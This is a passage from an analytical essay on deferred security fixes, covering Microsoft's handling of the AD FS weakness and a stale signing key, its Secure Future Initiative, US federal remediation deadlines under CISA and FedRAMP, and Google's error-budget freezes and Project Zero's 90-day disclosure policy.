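By Harris's account, a product manager gave him several reasons for refusing. A public warning would alert attackers. Turning off the feature would stop federal employees from getting into cloud services with the smart cards they had to use. That could alienate the government while Microsoft was hoping for a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. The single sign-in was also a selling point against Okta, a competitor whose customers had to sign in twice. Harris recalls the manager calling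 the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one". The manager also told him that a replacement for AD FS was planned, but it was unclear when customers would get it.

The worry about alerting attackers became much less relevant in 2017, when the security company CyberArk published a description of the weakness and a demonstration of how to exploit it. Harris went back to the response centre and the product team, but both stood by their decisions. He tried the centre again in 2018, after learning that the weakness was worse than he had thought. In March 2019, two researchers from another security company, Mandiant, presented a working attack at a conference after telling Microsoft about it.

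Meanwhile, Harris warned customers he knew. He says the New York Police Department agreed to turn the feature off on his advice. A senior technology official there confirmed the meeting to ProPublica and said the department had then worked out how best to protect itself, but did not say whether it turned the feature off. If Harris remembers correctly, at least one large organisation preferred the inconvenience to the risk once he had explained the choice.

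Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the public learned that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. Once inside their victims' networks, the hackers used the weakness Harris had reported to take data from federal agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single sign-in feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering the replacement for AD FS in 2022, about five years after the product manager had mentioned it.

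Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said the company's assessment of the weakness had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". The claim of consensus has some support, since about ten researchers from various companies asked what the big deal was when CyberArk described the weakness to them before publishing it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told Congress in 2021 that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said that they had used this technique in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, and that customers could have done more to protect themselves. Harris objects that customers never got the chance, because Microsoft did not warn them.

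The evidence for the business motives is weaker than the evidence for the warnings. It rests on Harris's memory of conversations with a manager who did not return ProPublica's calls, and Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. But three people who worked with him remembered that he was angry at the time because the product group was unwilling to address the weakness. Other former employees described incentives that could explain such a refusal. Warfield said that people in Azure, the cloud division, were promoted for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs.

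The response centre was also short of staff and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Dustin Childs, who worked there in the years before Harris's report, said employees learned to look for reasons to mark a case "won't fix". They often told researchers that a fix would come in "v-next", the next version of the product. The SDL also sets the next version as the deadline for exceptions, but the advisor at least records each exception at release.

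### Why the release gate did not help

ProPublica does not mention a Final Security Review of AD FS, so it is unclear whether any reviewer considered the weakness. Under the published rules, a review starts when a team wants to ship something, which may explain how the process could miss it. Harris found the weakness in a product that customers already had, and his report went to the response centre, where nobody had to certify anything for the product to stay on sale.

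The gate might not have caught the weakness at the next release of AD FS either. The bug bar limits known vulnerabilities, but the response centre had decided that this weakness did not cross a security boundary. A security advisor who accepted that classification would have had no exception to log for the team to correct in the following version.

The larger difference is who has to persuade the executives when people disagree. Before a launch, a deadlock between the advisor and the product team keeps the product off the market, so the team has to persuade them, but after a launch the product stays on the market and the person worried about security has to do it. Harris told ProPublica, "There's no place to go." He had appealed to senior managers, including the vice president who oversaw the response centre, and says they sent him back to the centre.

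Microsoft could have applied its escalation procedure to products already in use. Someone would have had to record the risk to customers alongside the business reasons for leaving the flaw unfixed, and two executives would have had to choose between them. They might still have chosen the contract, but they would have been responsible for the decision, and an expiry date could have made them review it after CyberArk's article and again after Mandiant's demonstration. Outsiders sometimes set a deadline, as Google's researchers do when they give companies 90 days before disclosing a flaw. But CyberArk publicized this weakness three years before the SolarWinds news, and Microsoft still did not advise customers to turn off the feature.

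### A key due for retirement in 2021

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks, found another deferral at Microsoft. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers an attack by hackers whom investigators linked to China. In May and June 2023, the hackers broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

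The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a user has signed in. Anyone who holds such a key can forge that proof. Companies replace their keys regularly so that a stolen one does not stay useful for long. Microsoft had automated the replacement for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. Its staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when they stopped altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual procedure.

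The key the hackers used dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked 26 months later. A separate error in Microsoft's software let the key, which should have worked only for consumer accounts, also open business and government mailboxes.

The manual procedure was in effect the interim control, and Microsoft stopped it before the permanent safeguard existed. That was understandable, since the risk from an old key was less certain than the immediate harm of an outage to customers. Microsoft also had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams that a key was too old, so the retirement date passed without anyone having to make a decision. If the delay had required an exception with an expiry date, someone would at least have had to ask for more time.

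The State Department discovered the intrusion, using a detailed access log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, the company still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

The Board concluded that the attack "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It said that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and that Microsoft had drifted from the principles in Gates's 2002 memo. The Board wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan with specific timelines and hold managers accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft give new features lower priority until it had made substantial security improvements. Smith said in prepared testimony to Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility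 for every issue in the review, the radio station WFDD reported in June 2024.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024 after the Board's review. In *Prioritizing security above all else* (Nadella, 2024), chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. He wrote that this could mean delaying new features or ending support for old systems. Gates had given almost the same instruction 22 years earlier, but its effect had faded. This time, Microsoft backed the instruction with money and supervision.

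Microsoft now ties part of its senior leaders' pay to progress towards its security milestones, a policy it announced in *Security above all else* (2024). Neither that announcement nor Nadella's memo specified the share. In August 2024, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review, GeekWire reported. Employees who neglect it may lose promotions, pay rises or bonuses, according to Personnel Today. Microsoft later simplified these reviews, and Business Chief's *Why is Microsoft Rolling Back its DEI Commitments?* describes security as the only topic that all staff must still address.

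These changes address Warfield's complaint fairly directly. In the procrastination model, they shift some of the burden of delay from customers to the managers who decide on it. But they work only for safeguards that are included in the milestones or in someone's goals. A manager in 2017 could have met every such target and still turned Harris away, unless one of the targets covered reports like Harris's.

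The new deputy chief information security officers may matter more in such cases. They share responsibility for security risks with the engineering groups and report progress directly to Microsoft's senior leaders, so an engineer whose product team has refused to fix a flaw can now take the problem to someone with access to those leaders. Fourteen of them had completed an inventory of the company's risks by April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). The company now keeps a central risk register.

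In 2024, senior leaders reviewed the programme's progress every week, and the board of directors reviewed it every quarter. By April 2025, the leaders were meeting every two weeks, as Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reported. The programme has continued since its first head, Charlie Bell, moved from leading security to a role in engineering quality in February 2026. Hayete Gallot came from Google to succeed him. Nadella announced both changes in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026).

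Microsoft did not announce a general feature freeze. Thurrott dismissed the company's claim that the programme was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft had not halted development as it did in 2002. Nadella's instruction relies on each employee to notice a conflict and delay their own work, whereas Google freezes releases when a service's measured failures exceed a limit.

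The May 2024 plan also lacked the timelines the Board had asked for. It listed 28 actions, 18 of which aimed to cover 100 per cent of something, such as user accounts or security logs. None had a completion date.

Microsoft has published regular progress reports since then. The table combines the April 2025 figures with those in the *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

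| Report | Reached target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Remainder of 28 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None reported | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | None reported | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

Only the first column of numbers counts finished work. Twenty-six months after the expansion, Microsoft had completed three objectives, about a ninth of the original list. The other labels are Microsoft's own judgements of work under way. Microsoft also warns that the programme's goals and objectives may change, so a later report could show more progress partly because an objective had changed.

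Figures for individual safeguards look better, because many objectives are nearly complete but have not reached their targets. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put coverage by sign-in methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) at 99.6 per cent in November 2025. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026 these methods protected 99.97 per cent of the combinations of user and device at the company. Microsoft had also removed 1.4 million unused applications, any of which could have given an attacker a way in. In May 2024, it had reported removing 730,000 outdated or substandard applications.

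Other work is less advanced or harder to judge. Microsoft had cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources on its networks and was extending network isolation across a million, but it did not say how many need isolating in total. Its default settings stopped 83 per cent of its software pipelines, the automated systems that build and release code, from fetching components from unapproved sources.

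Microsoft's switch to encryption that a future quantum computer could not break is at an earlier stage. The new methods are available on its major platforms, but the company still has to move its own products and services to them. It aims to finish moving the critical ones by 2029.

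## US government deadlines for unfixed security weaknesses

Microsoft can set and change its own deadlines for security work, but US federal agencies have less freedom to do so. An official must sign off on every system an agency runs, and each known weakness goes on a list with a date for fixing it. Since 2015, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also ordered civilian agencies to fix certain flaws by a deadline.

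### Permission to run with known gaps

Before a federal system goes into service, a senior agency official must sign an authorization to operate. By signing, the official accepts on the agency's behalf the risk that remains after assessors have tested the system's safeguards. The official may sign even if safeguards are missing, provided that the agency records each gap in a running list called a "plan of action and milestones" (POA&M). Each entry gives the weakness, the person who must fix it, the money and staff needed, the intermediate steps and the completion date. An authorization traditionally lasts up to three years, but the official can withdraw it sooner.

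Suppose an agency is about to open a website where people apply for disability payments. One invented entry might go like this:

| Date | What happens | What goes into the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Assessors find that administrators can open the applicants' database with only a password | The weakness, its severity, and the head of database operations as owner |
| 26 January | The agency restricts administrators to computers in its own offices | This interim control, $60,000 for a stronger sign-in system, and a due date of 30 June |
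| 1 February | The official signs the authorization | No change |
| 20 June | The supplier is late, and the official agrees to a three-month extension | A new date of 30 September, next to the old one |

If the new sign-in works by 30 September, an assessor tests it and closes the entry. If it doesn't, the official can grant another extension, require a tighter interim control, or withdraw the authorization and take the website offline. Under 2001 instructions from the White House budget office, the agency may not overwrite the original date, so anyone reading the list can see how late the work is.

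The customer-service team with the email agent had only a backlog ticket, with no budget and nobody who had to agree to a delay. But when the 30 September date in a POA&M entry passes, the entry just becomes overdue, and the authorization stays in force until the official acts. Withdrawing it would certainly hurt someone, the applicants first, whereas a break-in is only possible. An owner who knows this has little reason to fear withdrawal.

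The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's staff records, faced this choice in 2014. Its inspector general reported that November that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorization that year were running without a valid one, and recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. OPM kept them running. In April 2015, its chief information officer extended all the expired authorizations and those due to expire through fiscal 2016. Meanwhile, hackers stole records on about 21.5 million people from OPM. They were already in the network when the inspector general issued the report, so timely renewals might not have stopped them. The episode does suggest that an expired authorization does little to stop an agency from running a system it believes it needs.

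The evidence on how well agencies work through their lists comes from scattered audits of individual agencies, and it is not encouraging. FedScoop reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs failed its security audit again for fiscal 2025, with deficiencies in areas such as vulnerability management and access controls. The department disputes the findings.

The lists can also be short because nobody has found the weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined a DHS programme that assessed the government's most important systems. According to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), DHS completed 61 of the 142 assessments required in fiscal 2018 and 73 of 142 the next year. When DHS found weaknesses, it wanted agencies to fix them within 30 days. But its measure of progress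 did not account for agencies that could not do so and had submitted a repair plan instead, so it could not distinguish planned delays from neglect.

### Deadlines from outside the agency

DHS can act more directly by issuing binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey. In May 2015, it gave them 30 days to fix any critical flaw that its scanners found on their internet-facing systems. GAO found that over the next four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws on time, or 69 per cent. Compliance reached 87 per cent by 2017 but later fell, and DHS officials blamed the drop on a 35-day government shutdown.

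Agencies did worse under a 2016 directive, which gave them 45 days to deal with weaknesses in network equipment such as firewalls. Only half had done so within six months. Smart Cities Dive, citing GAO's findings, reported that the work took two years, partly because agencies had to replace devices too old to repair. DHS checked the 2015 repairs itself but did not consistently verify what agencies reported under other directives. Its checks may have helped in 2015, although replacing a firewall also takes longer than installing an update.

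The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that now runs these orders, issued the best-known directive, *BOD 22-01*, in November 2021. CISA keeps a public list of "known exploited vulnerabilities", flaws that attackers are known to have used and for which a clear remedy exists. *BOD 22-01* gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if the flaw had received its official identification number before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency, and from the spring of 2022 it mostly allowed three weeks.

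An agency that cannot fix a weakness by the deadline must take the affected machine off its network or isolate it. The agency can do this one machine at a time, so it is a more usable measure than withdrawing an authorization. CISA also grants no waivers, whereas a Microsoft team can ask its security advisor for an exception.

In practice the rule is less strict. CISA asks agencies with special difficulties to contact it to discuss other protections and an estimated repair date, and the result may resemble an extension. SecurityWeek notes that the directive sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Agencies report their progress to CISA, which sends an annual summary to senior officials, but the directive does not require CISA to publish each agency's record. It therefore lacks the public pressure behind Google's 90-day disclosure deadline, although a public list of agencies with unfixed flaws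 would also interest attackers.

The list is short compared with the number of known flaws. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* counts 244,134 flaws published between April 2021 and October 2026, of which 1,007, or 0.41 per cent, were on the list. *KEVGraph* (2026) puts the full list, which includes older flaws, at over 1,200 entries in March 2026, though the total was probably nearer 1,500 if it had kept growing at the 2023 rate of 17 a month. Fixing so few flaws first should not delay other fixes very much. If CISA listed every flaw that scores as severe, agencies would again have too many urgent flaws to prioritise.

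CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* reports that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws by 2023. That number means little without the total that needed fixing. The more useful figure is the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more, which CISA reported had fallen by 72 per cent at the agencies under the directive.

### How much of this the deadline causes

Organisations fix listed flaws faster than unlisted ones. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used data on more than a million organisations worldwide from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses. Half of the listed flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. The scans detect only weaknesses visible from outside, which include about a fifth of those on the list.

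Part of that gap arises because listed flaws are more often severe, and organisations tend to fix severe flaws sooner. Nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among critical flaws alone, the listed ones were fixed 2.6 times as fast as the others, compared with 3.5 times for the whole sample. The ratio was 1.8 for high-severity flaws, and there was almost no difference for medium-severity ones. Publicity probably explains some of the remaining gap, because a flaw that criminals are using attracts news coverage and urgent notices from the manufacturer whether or not CISA lists it.

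The deadline can explain very little of the gap, because it did not bind most of the organisations in the sample. If the list made them fix weaknesses faster, it did so by alerting them to the danger.

Federal agencies must meet the deadlines and other organisations need not, so comparing the two groups helps to isolate the deadlines' effect. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies met the one-week deadline for critical flaws 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 34.2 per cent for the others. Agencies might be better at repairs in general, and their record on unlisted flaws would help to show whether they are.

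CISA's figures partly avoid this problem because they compare each group with its own past. The share of long-exposed flaws fell by 72 per cent at the agencies under the directive, and by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to follow the directive. If the agencies had improved only as much as this second group, their share would have ended up almost two and a half times as high. However, CISA was assessing its own order, and the two groups may have started from very different positions.

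The deadline therefore probably causes some of the difference, perhaps about Edwards's 15 points, but less than the headline comparison of 174 and 621 days suggests. A better test looks feasible because a quarter of the recent flaws on the list joined it more than 117 days after they were published. A researcher with scanning data could check whether agencies sped up after the listing by more than private companies did. Both groups would hear about an attack, but only the agencies would have to meet the deadline.

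Organisations still miss the deadline more often than not. Only 40 per cent of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were gone by the due date. That figure somewhat understates how often organisations meet the deadline, because it includes forgotten machines that nobody maintains and flaws that Bitsight learned to detect only after their deadlines. More recently, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon that CISA officials cited when they replaced the directive.

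### Three days, or the next upgrade

CISA issued the replacement, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026, partly because attackers were exploiting flaws so quickly. CISA had already noted in the 2021 directive that attackers used half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, well before a two-week deadline would pass, and it expects AI to make attackers even faster.

An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether the affected machine is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack would give them. The agency must fix the flaw within three, 14 or 60 days, or can wait until the next major upgrade, according to Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*. In the worst cases, it must also check within those three days whether someone has already broken in.

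The new directive specifies which work should wait. CISA (2026) announced it as a way to fix high-risk flaws quickly "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities". At one large agency CISA analysed, 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The need to defer some repairs follows from Kleinrock's theorem, since an agency with the same staff can speed up some repairs only by slowing others.

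The last group has the same weakness as Boeing's 2017 plan because its date depends on another event. If Congress cuts the budget for an upgrade, the repairs are delayed too. Unlike in Boeing's plan, agencies must use published criteria to sort flaws into this group, and a flaw can move out of it if attackers begin to use it.

Agencies have to meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet, but they have had some practice with short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on one such order, which concerned PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up.

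### New repair windows for cloud services

Agencies also run much of their work on commercial cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies these services so that each agency does not have to assess them from scratch. For about a decade, providers scanned their systems once a month and entered what they found in a POA&M. They then had 30 days to fix high-severity flaws, 90 for moderate and 180 for low, according to Lunato and Hughes, writing for Knox Systems, which sells services in this market.

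The time limit ran from the scan that found the flaw, so a serious flaw that appeared the day after one scan could stay unfixed for nearly two months without the provider missing a deadline. The time allowed also depended on a general severity score, which does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or can reach it.

FedRAMP proposed new rules in August 2025, tested them, and released the final version in June 2026. Providers must now judge whether attackers can reach a flaw from the internet and are likely to be able to exploit it. They must also assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. For flaws on CISA's list, the timelines in BOD 26-04 apply unless the provider has a valid technical reason to depart from them. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also says that providers "should not" put new machines into service with a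 listed flaw. This is a release gate, but a weaker one than if FedRAMP had used "must", as it does elsewhere.

When a provider cannot remove a flaw, FedRAMP expects it to reduce the risk promptly and keep reducing it. For instance, a provider that makes a flaw unreachable from the internet may no longer need to repair it fully. This is sensible, but it allows an interim control to become permanent with FedRAMP's approval. Whoever reconnects the affected system to the internet, perhaps years later, may not know why it was restricted.

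The new rules were to become compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency of the plan. FedRAMP says it will then revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. Unlike the official in charge of the disability website, FedRAMP would impose the loss on a company that wants to keep its federal customers and can avoid the loss by complying.

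### When the list becomes paperwork

A common complaint about POA&Ms is that agencies can complete the paperwork without fixing the weaknesses. An agency can document every gap, extend each deadline before it passes, and remain as easy to attack as before. An official's signature accepting a gap may even reduce the pressure to fix it, because a manager who would have worried about an unexplained gap can now point to the official who accepted it. Auditors found something similar at the Small Business Administration, which fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten security areas in fiscal 2025. FedScoop reported that the agency's inspector general wrote that it "has defined policies but it has not consistently implemented them".

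The usual reply is that an unrecorded gap is worse, and Boeing's broken alert and Microsoft's overdue signing key support this view. At OPM, the expired authorizations were on record, so the inspector general could at least count them and press the director about them.

That reply justifies keeping the list, but the complaint is mostly about what agencies do with it. If only the people who keep extending an entry read it, it will do little more than the backlog ticket did. Requiring a more senior person to sign every second extension would at least bring in someone new. The 2015 directive went further, because DHS scanned the agencies' systems itself and did not have to rely on their reports of what they had fixed.

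Outside checks don't solve the problem OPM had in 2015, when it extended every expired authorization because it was unwilling to switch the systems off. FedRAMP may face the same choice in March 2027 if a cloud provider that many agencies depend on has not adopted the new rules.

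## Google's release freezes and 90-day disclosure deadline

Google has two rules whose penalties are easier to carry out than switching off a system people need. When one of its services fails too often, the team behind it must stop releasing new versions, but people can keep using the current one. When Google's security researchers find a flaw in another company's software, they publish the details after 90 days whether or not that company agrees. No official has to decide, when the time comes, that either penalty is worth imposing.

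### A budget for failure

Google sets a reliability target for each service, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests successfully over four weeks. The other 0.1 per cent is the "error budget", the share of requests that are allowed to fail. A service that gets a million requests in four weeks can fail up to 1,000 of them. A complete outage would use up the budget in about 40 minutes.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample set of rules for an invented online game. Google published it in one of its books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. The team releases new server code every day while the game meets its reliability target. If the game's failures over the past four weeks exceed its error budget, the team halts all changes until the service is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for problems ranked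 P0, the priority at which staff drop everything else.

The policy gives no one the power to grant an exception. If people disagree about how far a service has exceeded its error budget or what the rules require, the chief technology officer decides. A product manager who wants to release during a freeze therefore has to convince one of the most senior people in the company that the rule doesn't apply.

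Suppose the game fails completely for an hour on 3 March and otherwise works perfectly. It stays over budget until that hour drops out of the four-week window on 31 March, so the freeze lasts 28 days. Real services also lose part of their budget to small everyday errors. In the worked scenarios in *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018), these errors use up half the budget, which would leave room for an outage of only about 20 minutes.

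The freeze in this example ends on 31 March even if the team has done nothing about the cause. Thurgood's policy therefore has separate rules about what the developers work on. They must work on reliability if their own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget, or if a review shows that they could make the game less dependent on another system. If the fault lay with the company's network, or with another team that has frozen its own releases, they may keep building features but not release them. Thurgood writes that the policy is not a punishment and that it gives teams "permission to focus exclusively on reliability". Changes cause roughly 70 per cent of outages in his example, so a freeze also removes the most common source of new ones.

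### Repairs agreed after an outage

After a serious outage, a team holds a "postmortem", a review of what went wrong and which repairs would prevent a repeat. These repairs easily become deferred safeguards, because everyone has agreed to them and the service is working again. In Google's books, Thurgood notes that feature work competes with stability work, and *Embracing Risk* counts it as a drawback that engineers who reduce risk are not building anything users can see.

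The sample policy protects at least one repair from this competition. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the four-week budget, or about eight minutes of complete failure, the team must hold a postmortem that produces at least one P0 repair for the root cause. If one type of outage uses more than 20 per cent of the budget over a quarter, the team's plan for the next quarter must include a P0 item. Google publishes these plans, presumably to its own staff, and holds teams to them. Colleagues can then see whether a team did the work, whereas only the email agent's own team is likely to look at its backlog.

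Any other repairs from the same review still have to compete for time. Google's *Implementing SLOs* suggests ranking reliability projects by how much of the error budget each would save. A team might compare a tool that automatically withdraws bad releases with a system that keeps extra copies of its data. This is a sensible way to choose between projects only when the harms they prevent count against the error budget.

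### Harm that barely touches the budget

An error budget of this kind counts every failure equally. Suppose the customer-service team adopts the 99.9 per cent target and its agent sends 10,000 emails every four weeks. The budget then allows ten faulty emails. A misspelled name counts as much as a promise of a $50,000 refund, so the team could still release after four weeks with nine misspelled names and one such promise.

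Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If a missing safeguard creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster in any four weeks, the team has about an 88 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. Until a disaster happens, the budget gives the team no reason to build the safeguard, and the freeze begins only afterwards. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, so a limit based on crashes would have let Boeing keep deferring the alert for all of that time.

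A freeze could even delay the safeguard. The email agent's approval gate may not count as a security fix, in which case the team would have to hold it back with the new features unless someone ranks it P0.

A team can partly avoid this problem by budgeting for warning signs that are common enough to count, such as drafts that an employee has to correct or, in Boeing's case, flights on which the two vanes disagreed. But someone has to identify the right warning sign first, and some disasters have none. For harm that is both rare and severe, a release gate that requires the safeguard to exist seems safer, because it does not depend on failures accumulating first.

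### Ninety days, then publication

Google's second rule, the 90-day disclosure deadline, has more than a decade of results, unlike Thurgood's invented game. Project Zero is a Google team, formed in 2014, that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its researchers had previously let vendors, the companies and projects that make the software, choose when a flaw became public, and had done so for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) reports that vendors took more than six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some of them.

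Since 2014, the team has generally given vendors 90 days before it publishes the technical details. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes its report with an assessment of the vendor's reasons. Publication may still not persuade a determined vendor to fix the flaw, as happened with Microsoft and AD FS.

The team has changed its terms several times. In January 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Microsoft (2015) had asked it to wait, and complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". The next month, Google (2015) announced a grace period for vendors that commit to a release date within 14 days after the deadline. In 2021, the team added time for users to install fixes. If a vendor met the deadline, the team would publish the details 30 days after the fix. If a vendor used the grace period and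 released a fix on day 100, the team would publish on day 120 (Willis, 2021). Vendors had only seven days to fix flaws that attackers were already using.

In July 2025, the team began publishing a notice of each flaw within about a week of reporting it. According to Willis (2025), the notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. It is mainly for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker might finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers. A phone maker that knows about the report can ask for the fix.

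### How many repairs arrive in time

By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero published them. The team puts the share at 96.9 per cent of 1,927 flaws since the grace period began. Vendors fixed 1,629 of those (84.5 per cent) within the 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. These figures leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022) counted 14 such flaws among the 376 that the team reported from 2019 to 2021.

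Schoen also broke down the repair times for those three years:

| Vendor | Average days, 2019 | Average days, 2020 | Average days, 2021 | Fixed by day 90, all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 | 73 of 84 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 | 61 of 80 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 | 53 of 56 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 | 24 of 25 |
| All vendors | 67 | 54 | 52 | 294 of 346 |

The samples are small, and the researchers choose what to examine, so part of the improvement may come from a change of targets. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slow because it normally releases security updates once a month. Release schedules also mattered for web browsers. For 75 flaws in three browsers, developers took an average of nine days to write a repair and publish its code, then another 37 to release it to users, so a deadline that only sped up the programming would have saved little time.

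Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025*, a list kept under its 2025 policy, covers flaws that the team reported from June to December of that year. By March 2026, vendors had closed 37 of the 38 flaws with usable dates, but only 24 within 90 days. They took 81 days on average. Three flaws in BigWave, a Google product, took about 200 days each.

On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* listed 46 flaws that the team had reported at least 90 days earlier. Vendors had closed 37 of them on time (80 per cent) and three late, and six were still open. The 40 closed cases took an average of 50 days. Including the open cases at their ages on that date raises the average to 68 days.

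Five of the six overdue flaws are in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest two had been open for 231 days. Google's researchers appear to list the company's own failures along with everyone else's. The threat of bad publicity evidently does not guarantee a prompt repair, even at the company that set the deadline.

Of the on-time cases from 2026, vendors closed 15 within 30 days, seven between days 30 and 70, and 15 between days 70 and 90. The procrastination model predicts a rush just before the deadline, although monthly update schedules could produce much the same pattern.

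Project Zero cannot prove how much its deadline speeds up repairs, because it has no comparison group of similar flaws without one. Google reported in 2015 that vendors had fixed 95 per cent of recent flaws within 90 days, but it counted only flaws that the team had both reported and seen fixed since the previous October, which left out most of the slow ones. There is better evidence from individual vendors. Project Zero says one responded 40 per cent faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. The earlier six-month waits for fixes also suggest that the deadline has an effect. Vendors may not treat other people's reports as well, and Schoen acknowledges that Project Zero's may get quicker attention because its threat to publish is credible.

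### Exposed users and rushed patches

Microsoft complained in 2015 that publishing a flaw before customers can install a fix may harm them. Project Zero replies that attackers often know of the flaw already, so keeping quiet protects users less than vendors assume. Its reports also usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker has to combine. The team argues that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. Vendors also tend to release a fix soon after missing a deadline, which leaves attackers little time. The team concludes that publishing a few unfixed flaws has a neutral effect on attackers in the short term, while the pressure on vendors benefits users for years. It cites observed attacks as support but gives no figures.

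Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions to the deadline when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. The team has made five exceptions in 12 years, so a vendor has little reason to expect one. It keeps a public record of each case. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors.

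The other objection is that a vendor in a hurry will fix the symptom and miss the cause. Willis (2020) largely accepted this, writing that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks" and that pressure for speed might make this problem worse. Before 2020, the team could publish as soon as a fix appeared. For 2020, it promised to wait the full 90 days by default, so that a vendor that finished early could use the remaining time to look for related flaws and get the fix to users.

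A vendor could also gain time from a weak repair, whether or not it meant to. HotHardware's *Google Project Zero Discloses Privilege Escalation Flaw In Windows After Incomplete Patch* describes a Windows flaw that Microsoft tried to fix in June 2020. Project Zero found that the repair was incomplete, told Microsoft in September, and gave it another 90 days. Maddie Stone, a member of the team, thought that a bad repair did not deserve a new deadline but that the policy did not clearly cover the case. Under the 2021 rules, when the team found a variant of a flaw it had already reported, it added the variant to the original report and set no new deadline. That removed the advantage of a weak repair. The team's figures do not show whether deadlines cause weak repairs, because they record when a vendor closed a report and not how well it fixed the flaw.

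### Shorter deadlines because of AI

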